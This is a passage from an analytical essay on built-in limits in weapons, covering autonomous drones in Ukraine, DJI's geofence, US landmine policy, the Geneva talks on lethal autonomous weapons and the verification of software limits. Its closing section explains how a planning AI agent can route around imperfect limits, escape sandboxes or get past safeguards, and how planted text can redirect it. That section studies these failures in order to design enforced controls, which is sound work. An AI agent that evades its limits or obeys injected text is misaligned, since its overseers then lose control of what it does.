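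SpaceX can loosen or tighten these limits at any time, and so could anyone who gained control of its network or put enough pressure on its management. This gives recipients a reason to find a replacement. Ukraine now strikes targets hundreds of kilometres inside Russia with drones it builds itself, which no supplier's launcher lock restricts.

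## Do operators keep limits that cost them effectiveness?

Operators sometimes weaken a limit, as Morris and the developers of Stuxnet did to reach more computers. The temptation is strong because a limit that stops wrong attacks also stops some legitimate ones.

### Two sensors, two rules

Suppose a weapon has two independent sensors that check whether an attack is legitimate. Each sensor wrongly signals a stop in 5% of legitimate attacks and fails to signal one in 5% of illegitimate attacks.

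If either sensor can stop the weapon, a legitimate attack goes ahead only when both sensors classify it correctly, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The other 9.75% are false stops. An illegitimate attack gets through only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If stopping the weapon requires both sensors, false stops fall to 0.25%, but illegitimate attacks get through 9.75% of the time.

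Now suppose a force launches 1,020 attacks, of which 1,000 are legitimate and 20 are not.

| Rule | False stops | Missed stops | Legitimate attacks halted | Illegitimate attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can stop the weapon | 9.75% | 0.25% | 97.5 | 0.05 |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.5 | 1.95 |

The looser rule, which requires agreement, results in 95 more completed attacks and 1.9 more wrong ones. The stricter rule is therefore worth keeping only if one wrong attack is worse than 50 failed missions. An operator who counts only failed missions picks the looser rule, because it reduces them from about 98 to about 3.

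An operator could choose the looser rule without being callous. Over 100 of these missions, a unit using that rule would complete about nine more attacks and have a better than 80% chance of making no wrong attack. If it did make one, it might not find out. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds to check afterwards. Better sensors would reduce both kinds of error, but they add expense and weight, while changing the rule adds neither.

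### Drones that keep attacking when the link breaks

In Ukraine, the radio link was the limit that most reduced operators' effectiveness. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls dependence on the link the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. Control by link also requires a crew, typically three to six people for a single strike by a small drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander.

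The need for a link to a pilot worked as a limit, though nobody added it as a safety feature, because a drone with no pilot could not carry out an attack. This limit greatly reduced the drones' effectiveness. If jamming breaks the link in half of all attacks, half of the legitimate attacks end in a false stop, ten times the rate of one sensor in the example above.

Both armies responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. The pilot flies the drone near the target, selects it and hands over control to the software, which steers using the drone's camera. C. J. Chivers described one such attack for The New York Times Magazine in December 2025, in a text reproduced online as *Ukranian Drones*. A Ukrainian pilot released a drone called a Bumblebee towards a building that Russian soldiers were using. The drone lost its signal on the way down, continued without it and exploded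 against an outside wall. Drones flown by human pilots had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the attack hurt anyone inside.

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated in early 2025 that drones with this kind of guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as piloted ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If a piloted drone hits one time in five, a guided one would hit three or four times in five, and a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five. Ukraine had bought only about 10,000 of these drones by then, and the first crews to get them may have been better than average. Even a much smaller gain would make a commander reluctant to return to piloted drones.

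Bondar also estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%. Adoption seems to have started more slowly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that year that the drones used AI to find and strike the aircraft after losing their signal, but it also cites the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, which found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art, a site that covers the war, was reporting that large-scale use of AI targeting had begun in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace and that the new guidance made drones immune to it. That is true of jamming aimed at the drone's link to its operator,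 but Russia can still interfere with satellite navigation on the way to the target or put out decoys.

### What replaced the link

On a drone like the Bumblebee, the main replacement is a lock on a target that a person has chosen. The battery still limits how far the drone can fly, and the single warhead limits it to one strike. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, March 2025) found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

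A target lock can't account for anything that changes after the pilot gives up control. If the pilot does so 500 m from a building and the drone flies at 20 m/s, nobody can call off the attack during the last 25 seconds, even if a civilian walks up to the door. For a fixed-wing drone that flies at 50 m/s and starts its final approach 10 km out, that period is more than three minutes.

The change probably also prevents some harm. A piloted drone that loses its link may come down anywhere with a live warhead, while a guided drone is more likely to hit what the pilot chose. This makes people elsewhere along the route safer, though bystanders near the target are worse off if the situation changes.

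That balance depends on a person choosing the target. *Defining Autonomy* describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, in which a drone plans its route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone guided from start to finish by an experimental AI system killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed with no human in the loop.

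No pilot chose the target, so only the drone's programmed search area, target check and range could have protected the three people. The deaths don't show which of these failed, or whether the drone had a meaningful target check. If its crew had sent it to attack fuel supplies, a petrol station may have been the kind of target it was meant to hit.

CSIS argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" when Russia learns from every engagement. It treats delay as harmful, much as the operator in the example treats a false stop. But CSIS wants to run the experiments in American training exercises, where testers could count both false stops and missed stops. They would learn about missed stops only if the exercises included buses, ambulances and empty buildings for the drones to encounter.

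### DJI's geofence

The Chinese drone maker DJI removed a limit from its civilian drones in peacetime, so jamming can't explain the removal. DJI introduced the limit, a geofence called GEO, in 2013. Two years later it announced a "mandatory" update for the United States and Europe that would warn pilots near restricted airspace and stop their drones from entering it, according to Fortune (2015).

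On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warning zones. Its apps now show the Federal Aviation Administration's map and alert the pilot, who can continue flying. DJI (2025) said that few drone rules existed when it created its geofencing system, GEO, and that regulators have since mapped restricted areas and begun to enforce their rules. Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, makes offenders easier to find. DJI also cited the principle that the operator is ultimately responsible.

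heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* (2025) raised the possibility that American import restrictions on DJI had given it less reason to help protect American airspace. The company's record in Europe counts against this, since it had been making the same change there since January 2024.

Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) objected that drones under 250 g would lose the geofence even though their pilots can switch Remote ID off. It cited a DJI drone of this size that had damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before. The collision illustrates the gap in Remote ID, since the FBI expected to need other means to find the pilot, but it is a poor argument for the old geofence, which DJI had not yet removed when the drone hit the aircraft. Even when switched on, Remote ID can help the police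 find a pilot but can't stop the drone.

According to Newsshooter, DJI told its critics that GEO had always been an educational tool, not a means of enforcement, and that warnings remained. But GEO had prevented drones from crossing a boundary, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

GEO's false stops hurt DJI's customers, such as a surveyor who had permission to work near an airport but whose drone would not take off. Missed stops endanger airline passengers and firefighting crews, who have no say in which drone the surveyor buys. DJI announced no change to another limit, which protects the customer's drone by bringing it home when it loses contact or its battery runs low.

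### Self-destruction and American landmine policy

Successive American presidents kept the requirement that anti-personnel mines self-destruct and self-deactivate, but disagreed about where forces could use the mines and who could have them. Since 2011, US forces have been allowed to use only anti-personnel mines that meet this requirement, according to Just Security. The Pentagon calls them "non-persistent". The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves.

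| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | The Trump administration allows non-persistent mines anywhere, on the authority of regional commanders |
| June 2022 | The Biden administration confines anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula and rules out producing or exporting them |
| November and December 2024 | The Biden administration agrees to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | The second Trump administration again removes the geographic limit |

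*Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, notes that the last change returned policy to roughly where it stood in 2020. The Biden administration described the transfers to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to its own rule (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's December 2025 memo (Department of War, 2025) requires every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup that deactivates it. This is stricter than Amended Protocol II because it covers hand-laid mines as well as scattered ones. The department, then called the Department of Defense, had set the same 30-day rule in 2020.

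Other restrictions are much looser. Commanders may authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Asked in 2020 what would count as exceptional, a Pentagon official replied that "war is exceptional". The 2025 memo also called for a new permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. In April, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026).

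Mercado made the fullest official argument for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves in *Landmine Policy*, the Pentagon's January 2020 statement. Mercado argued that giving them up would lead to more American deaths, because mines slow and channel a larger enemy force, and that these mines would not threaten civilians after the war. Mercado put the chance that one is still active after its set period at 6 in a million.

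That figure is hard to believe given the count in Kuwait, where at least 0.9% of Gator mines failed to destroy themselves. For both to be true, the battery back-up would have to fail in only about one in 1,500 of the mines whose timers had failed. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the United States last produced these mines in 1997, so their failure rates are now unpredictable and often unknown.

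The Stimson Center's other objection would apply even to a perfect timer. The timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but the mine still can't distinguish a soldier from a child during that time.

Reports from Iran in March 2026 illustrate the problem. *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) describes images of Gator anti-vehicle mines in Kafari, a village near Shiraz. At least three lay about 2 km from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. Iranian state media said the mines had killed several people. The United States is the only party to the war known to have such mines, but Central Command declined to say whether it had used them, and CBS News could not verify the images.

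Villagers have time to pick up a Gator mine even when its self-destruct timer is set to the minimum of four hours, and some mines of this type explode when moved, a weapons specialist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The self-destruct explosion also endangers anyone nearby who doesn't know when it will happen.

### Does a limit license wider use?

If a limit makes a weapon seem acceptable, commanders may use it more often or in more places. Suppose, with invented figures, that a minefield without timers would injure 10 civilians in its first month and 90 over the following decades. Perfect timers would prevent the 90 later injuries. But if the timers led commanders to lay ten times as many minefields, the mines would still injure 100 civilians, all in the first month.

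Operators have dropped some limits openly. In 2020 the Pentagon explained that its policy no longer distinguished between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines because all of its mines had safety features. It was using a limit on how long the mines stay active to justify dropping a distinction between targets. The Stimson Center objected in *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* that commanders could now use the mines in any area where they thought them necessary. Amnesty International USA similarly objected that the 2025 reversal would erode the prohibition on these weapons.

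The best reply is that American forces have rarely used self-destructing anti-personnel mines, even when permitted to. By 2014 they had held that permission for more than three years, and Just Security found that they had seen no need to use the mines. The only known use since 1991 was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Abramson reports no further use up to the end of 2025, including more than two years under the permissive 2020 policy.

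This reply is strong for American forces but weak for exports. In 2024, according to FCNL, supporters of transferring anti-personnel mines to Ukraine argued that self-destruction made the mines safer. This argument helped bring about the transfers, which ended a 32-year American ban on exporting such mines.

The reports from Iran are inconclusive. The images show only anti-vehicle mines, which the Biden administration's restrictions on anti-personnel mines did not cover, so American forces could have dropped them without Hegseth's memo. Human Rights Watch worries that anti-personnel mines were dropped too, because Gator dispensers usually carry both kinds. If they were, the objection would be much stronger.

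The effect on civilians also depends on what a commander would have done without a weapon that has a built-in limit. If the commander would otherwise have laid mines that last for decades, using mines with a timer saves lives. American forces have given up those long-lasting mines, so their alternative is to bomb the road or leave it open.

### Why operators want some limits

Bellovin, Landau and Lin see the same effect as an advantage, because commanders and political leaders like to have many options and can use a weapon in more situations if it does less unintended damage. Critics of landmines call this a licence to use such weapons. Sabotaging centrifuges may be better than bombing the building that houses them, but a leader who would never have ordered the bombing may still order the sabotage.

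Stuxnet's operators wanted to stay hidden, and damage at an unrelated factory might have started an investigation. This gave them a selfish reason to make the target check very narrow, but less reason to restrict copies that did no damage.

**Limits can protect the operator's own forces.** A minefield that expires lets the army that laid it advance across the same ground later. Hegseth's memo lists lower risk to American forces among the benefits of these mines. It also allows the services to buy systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes, which would give commanders even more freedom to move.

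Under the laws of war, a commander must weigh an attack's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage, and change or cancel the attack if the harm would be excessive. A limit that reduces the expected harm can therefore get a weapon approved for a target it otherwise couldn't be used against. But a unit that can adjust the limit after approval may still loosen it to complete more missions.

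A government that wants a small war has good reason to stop its weapons from starting a larger one. In 1940, German bombers aiming for London's docks hit the centre of the city, which Hitler had placed off limits. The British responded by bombing Berlin, where they also hit homes by mistake, and Germany then began the Blitz, apparently in retaliation. The reason to prevent escalation weakens once a war is already large, as it is in Ukraine.

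### Which limits survive

The two-sensor example gives the opposite answer if missed stops harm the operator's own side. Suppose the 1,020 attacks are torpedo shots, and in 20 of them the torpedo turns back towards the submarine that fired it. Letting either sensor stop the torpedo wastes 95 more shots and prevents about 1.9 hits on the submarine. Any crew would choose that rule, although the sensors and their error rates are the same.

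Limits that serve the mission or protect the operator's own side tend to last. The target lock on Ukrainian drones has spread because it produces hits. The United States has kept self-destructing mines through every policy change since 2011, partly because the timer causes commanders little trouble. If a minefield expires too soon, aircraft can drop another. Limits that mainly protect other people have been less likely to last. American administrations twice removed the geographic limit on mines, and DJI removed its no-fly zones, though only after regulators had introduced their own rules.

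A limit that protects only strangers can last if it rarely gets in the operator's way or if the operator can't remove it. Otherwise, someone with power over the operator has to make removing the limit worse for the operator than giving up the missions it stops.

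## What do law and military policy require, and can anyone check?

Treaties set specific rules on built-in limits for mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions. For other weapons that select their own targets, the general law of war prohibits certain results but lets designers choose how to prevent them. After more than ten years of talks on whether to add specific rules, states had agreed on a set of principles by December 2026, but not on a binding text.

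### The general law of war

Commanders may not use a weapon if they can't direct its effects at a military target or limit them as the law requires. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, starts from the position that autonomous weapons do not violate international law in principle. Their legality therefore depends on how people build and use them, and a scope limit can make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. For example, a long-range drone that attacks any large vehicle might be unlawful over a city but lawful if a geofence keeps it over a stretch of desert that holds only an enemy tank brigade.

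A target fingerprint does not by itself satisfy the duty to verify a target. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack, not to a category. A commander may correctly decide that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the object a sensor detects may still be an ice-cream van. Either a person has to verify the object before launch, or the weapon's sensor has to be good enough to do it afterwards. The law requires what is feasible, not certainty, and no treaty sets a limit on how often a fingerprint may be wrong, whereas the mine rules include a numerical limit.

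States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of each new weapon. Each state conducts its own reviews and rarely publishes the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

### The December 2025 draft

The talks take place in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocol covers landmines. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It then lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control, including these:

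- Restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures cover most kinds of scope limit that designers use, but the draft gives no figures, so a perimeter could enclose one airfield or a whole province.

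The words "and/or" weaken the second measure. A state could meet it with a remote order to stop and no built-in mechanism, in which case an enemy could remove the only safeguard by jamming the link. A state could also rely on the battery running out, even if the weapon can do all its damage first. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would have required both a way for people to stop the weapon and a mechanism that works without them.

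### The argument over the limits

The group met for its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists the main limits then in the draft. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later proposed changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the delegates' debate on them.

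| Limit | December 2025 draft | Text under debate in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Restrict the types, and attack only military objects | Types remained, but the restriction to military objects had apparently gone |
| Duration | Restrict it | Remained |
| Area | Restrict it, and set a defined perimeter | Area remained, but the separate perimeter clause had apparently gone |
| Number of engagements | Restrict it | In the draft on 1 September, but cut from the chair's proposal |
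| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon |

Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the reference to the number of engagements restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that limiting how many attacks a weapon can make before a person has to reauthorise it is a very practical safeguard. This is a good argument because time and area limits don't cap the number of attacks. A drone with eight missiles could fire all of them within an hour and inside a small geofence.

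Delegates disagreed even more about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the text already set no maximum area or duration and required only that users be able to limit the scale of an operation. Canada replied that the measures were neither existing obligations nor cumulative ones. Israel described them as examples of practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate".

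Under a related proposal, people would keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, so nobody could usefully step in. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people can apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one. Built-in limits could help reconcile the two positions, since a person can set an air-defence system's area and duration beforehand and leave the individual shots to the machine.

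According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September, Pakistan gave the clearest reply to this kind of wording by distinguishing care, which describes how a person behaves, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander could study the forecasts diligently and still launch a weapon that has no built-in limits and that nobody can stop.

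### What the adopted report kept

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The December draft had described components that were "functionally integrated". The new wording is looser and could include a distant sensor that only sometimes feeds data to a weapon.

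Whether a system falls under the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript from shortly before adoption, the chair also distinguished between people choosing a particular formation in advance and giving the weapon a class of targets and letting it select which members to attack. On this reading, Harpy is an autonomous weapon because it selects among the radars it detects, while a Ukrainian drone that can only follow a target its pilot has locked onto probably is not.

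The negotiators described the rest of the report a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report still prohibited some weapons and subjected the others to measures of control. It also kept the idea of human involvement, though "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly. The chair said the report still included measures for exercising that control and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects.

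Other clauses were dropped. France listed legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements. The December draft had covered both. Losing the review clause matters for built-in limits because an update can remove a geofence from a weapon that lawyers have already approved. The United States confirmed that the group had not agreed on when and how to review modifications. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

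The report also has little legal force. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not fully reflect the progress states had made.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

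The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news site. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. It had said in September that human control was important but each state should choose its own methods.

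Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The number of countries backing negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the Review Conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

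Russia is right that general law already prohibits a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. But that law sets no maximum search area, so each state decides for itself whether, for example, 10 square kilometres is acceptable but 1,000 is not. A protocol would help only if it were more specific than the December draft.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A majority could then adopt a text without American or Russian consent. But neither country joined those bans, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do less good without two of the states that develop and use them. South Africa and South Korea, which disagree on how fast to move, both warned against splitting the talks between forums.

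### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 comes closer to an engineering requirement than anything agreed in Geneva. The 2012 version required an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time the commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or seek further input from the operator. The 2023 version kept this rule and extended it to geographic area and other operational constraints.

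For example, a drone that can't find its target within the hour its commander intended has to end the attack or request more time. If an enemy has jammed its communications link, it can't send the request, so it has to end the attack.

The directive sets no maximum time or area, though. A commander who intends a weapon to search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours can comply with a weapon that does exactly that. The limit ensures that the weapon follows the commander's intentions, which only the general law of war restricts.

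The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the communications link failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. For example, a drone could finish attacking a target its pilot had locked, but it could not start looking for its own targets.

The US directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) annotated, applies from design to use and covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems from this review, such as certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities, so it would cover neither Stuxnet, which had a narrow target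 check, nor NotPetya, which had none.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president directed the military and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the stop-or-ask rule will change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

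A change to the directive could affect private contracts too. Varella reports the alleged wording of OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats have refused to equate that with human control. If the Pentagon reads the contract the same way, the clause may restrict very little.

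### Norms for cyber operations

The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies the law of war to cyber operations. Its 2017 second edition treats a cyber weapon as indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The manual is influential but does not bind states.

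The rule concerns harmful effects, so a worm does not break it merely by spreading widely. A weapon like NotPetya would break it, while Stuxnet's target check would count heavily in Stuxnet's favour. The rule applies only in armed conflict, and states carry out most cyber operations outside armed conflict.

Britain's National Cyber Force, which combines intelligence and military staff, published principles for its own operations in April 2023. It aims to be accountable (working under legal and political oversight), precise (aiming operations carefully) and calibrated (assessing their likely impact). Ministers, judicial commissioners and a parliamentary committee oversee different parts of this work. Unlike the public, they can ask for evidence that a payload has a target check. But the principles don't say which limits a payload must have, and an operation can be precise even if its payload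 has no expiry date.

Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work made a more concrete proposal in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, published by Lawfare in August 2021. They wrote it after two large espionage campaigns, one through SolarWinds and one against Microsoft Exchange mail servers. In the Exchange campaign, the intruders left backdoors on tens of thousands of servers, where criminals could find and use them. Under the proposal, states would test their tools before use, avoid indiscriminate targeting, constrain automation and keep third parties out of their backdoors. The last measure is notable because five years earlier Aitel had dismissed the danger of others reusing captured cyber weapons.

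These norms are useful mainly because they give a state's own lawyers and engineers something to check before release. They are less useful against a state that doesn't want to follow them, because the proposal relies on states seeing an interest in restraint. An attacker that accepts damage abroad, as NotPetya's did, has little reason to pay for more testing.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

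An inspector can measure a missile's fuel tank or count a drone's warheads. Changing either takes work and may leave visible traces. To verify a software limit, an inspector has to confirm that the code contains the limit, that the weapon runs that code, and that nobody changes the code after the inspection.

Suppose an owner has removed the limit from 100 of its 1,000 weapons. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one altered weapon. But the inspection covers only the software installed that day, so the owner could install the approved software on all 1,000 before the inspector arrives and replace it the next morning.

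The December 2025 draft has no inspection clause. It calls on states to review their own weapons and investigate incidents themselves, and it encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Before the September report was adopted, Turkey stated that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

States have good military reasons for this secrecy, since an enemy who knows a weapon's target fingerprint or lost-link procedure can exploit it more easily. Publishing a limit so that others can trust it may therefore help an enemy defeat it.

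### Ways to check, and their weaknesses

**Comparing the software with an approved copy.** An inspector could read the code once and compute its hash, a value that changes if the code does. Later, the inspector would have the weapon report the hash of its current software. A cheating owner could program the weapon to store the old hash and repeat it. To prevent this, the inspector can send a new random number each time and require a hash of that number combined with the code. A weapon that still holds a spare copy of the approved code can compute the right answer while running something else. The inspector can fill the unused memory with random data to leave no room for a spare copy, but this won't work if the owner has added a hidden memory chip.

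Even an accurate hash of a weapon's program may not show where the weapon can operate, because crews often load its boundary and search area separately before each flight. If a crew replaced a square 3 km across with one 300 km across, the program's hash would stay the same. An inspector would also have to check the mission data, which few armies would allow in wartime.

Inspectors could test a geofenced weapon by flying it towards its boundary to see whether it turns back. They would not need the source code, so the owner could keep more of the design secret. But software can detect a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test and allowed much more pollution on the road. A weapon's software could similarly enforce the geofence only at a known test range.

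In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a tamper-evident record of each engagement by a remotely operated weapon. A treaty body would receive only a hash of the record, so the contents would stay secret unless someone alleged a violation. The state would then produce the record, and the treaty body could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it. A similar record could show where an autonomous weapon was when it attacked and how long it had been searching.

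The hash proves that the record hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate. A drone misled by spoofed navigation signals, for example, would record a false position. A single-use weapon also destroys its log when it explodes, unless it transmits the log first. The weapons that most need built-in limits have no working link for sending it, so investigators would have only the settings that the crew recorded before launch.

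The limit could be put in a separate unit, much as NASA's Safeguard keeps the geofence apart from the autopilot. Inspectors could examine and seal a simple unit of this kind while the owner kept the rest of the weapon secret. This looks like the most practical option for a state that wants to show good faith, although inspectors would still have to check the wiring and the boundary, and return later to check the seal for tampering. A state that decided to abandon the limit in a war could remove the unit.

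None of these methods suits cyber weapons before an attack. Letting a foreign inspector read the code reveals the flaw it exploits, which the target can then fix. The attacker can also easily make a second copy without the limit, and there is no stockpile to count.

Outsiders have had more success checking weapons after they were used. Clearance teams in Kuwait and Lebanon found enough duds to contradict official failure rates, and analysts who recovered Stuxnet could read the code that checked for its target. Such evidence can expose a false claim, but it comes too late for the first victims. A recovered copy of malware also shows only what that copy would have done, and its owner may have released others with different limits.

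## Can built-in limits hold an AI agent that plans its own actions?

Analysts who read Stuxnet's code could work out what it would do on a given computer, because programmers had written every rule it followed. They could not do this for an agent built on a learned model, because its behaviour comes from training on many examples. Such an agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps, and tries something else when a step fails.

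A worm that meets a blocked connection gives up or repeats the same attempt, but a planning agent may look for another way to reach its goal. It may treat a deliberate limit the same way. This can happen if the goal is easier to reach outside the limit, even if the agent has no desire for freedom.

An imperfect limit is less likely to hold against an agent that keeps trying. If a filter wrongly passes 1% of forbidden actions, a program that makes one forbidden attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. An agent that tries 100 different routes has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the filter's errors are independent.

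In its June progress report, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents of "overreach" by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended (METR, 2026). Its examples include breaking out of a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) and getting around safeguards.

### Instructed and enforced limits

A designer can instruct an agent to stay on one network. This is an instructed limit, which the model has to interpret and apply to each step. Training can make the model more likely to comply, but the model still determines whether the next step would violate the limit.

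An enforced limit uses separate code or hardware to block a prohibited step, regardless of the model's reasoning. For example, a gateway can drop all traffic to other networks.

An instructed limit fails if the agent is wrong about its situation, for instance if it misidentifies the network it is on. An adversary can also plant text in a file or message that the agent will read, hoping the model will treat it as a new instruction. Such text does not affect an enforced limit, but an enforced limit can restrict only what its code can measure. For example, a gateway cannot apply the instruction "do not disrupt medical care", but a model might, by recognizing patient records on a server that no list identifies as a hospital's.

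Designers therefore have good reason to enforce the outer boundary in code and to use instructions for judgements inside it. The agent must not be able to change or disable that code. If it has administrator rights on the computer that runs the gateway, it can switch the gateway off.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

NASA's Safeguard, the geofence unit that can overrule a drone's autopilot, uses runtime assurance, in which a small verified system restrains software that is too complicated to verify. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. ASTM, a standards organisation, published an aviation standard for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

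The system works as follows:

1. An untrusted planner, which the standard calls the complex function, proposes an action.
2. An input manager checks that the sensor data are consistent before the other safety components use them.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with a threshold inside the real boundary.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch takes control from the planner and gives it to a recovery function, a trusted backup that keeps the aircraft safe.
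5. Once the aircraft is back in its normal range, the planner may regain control. Designers have to prevent the switch from flicking rapidly between the two.

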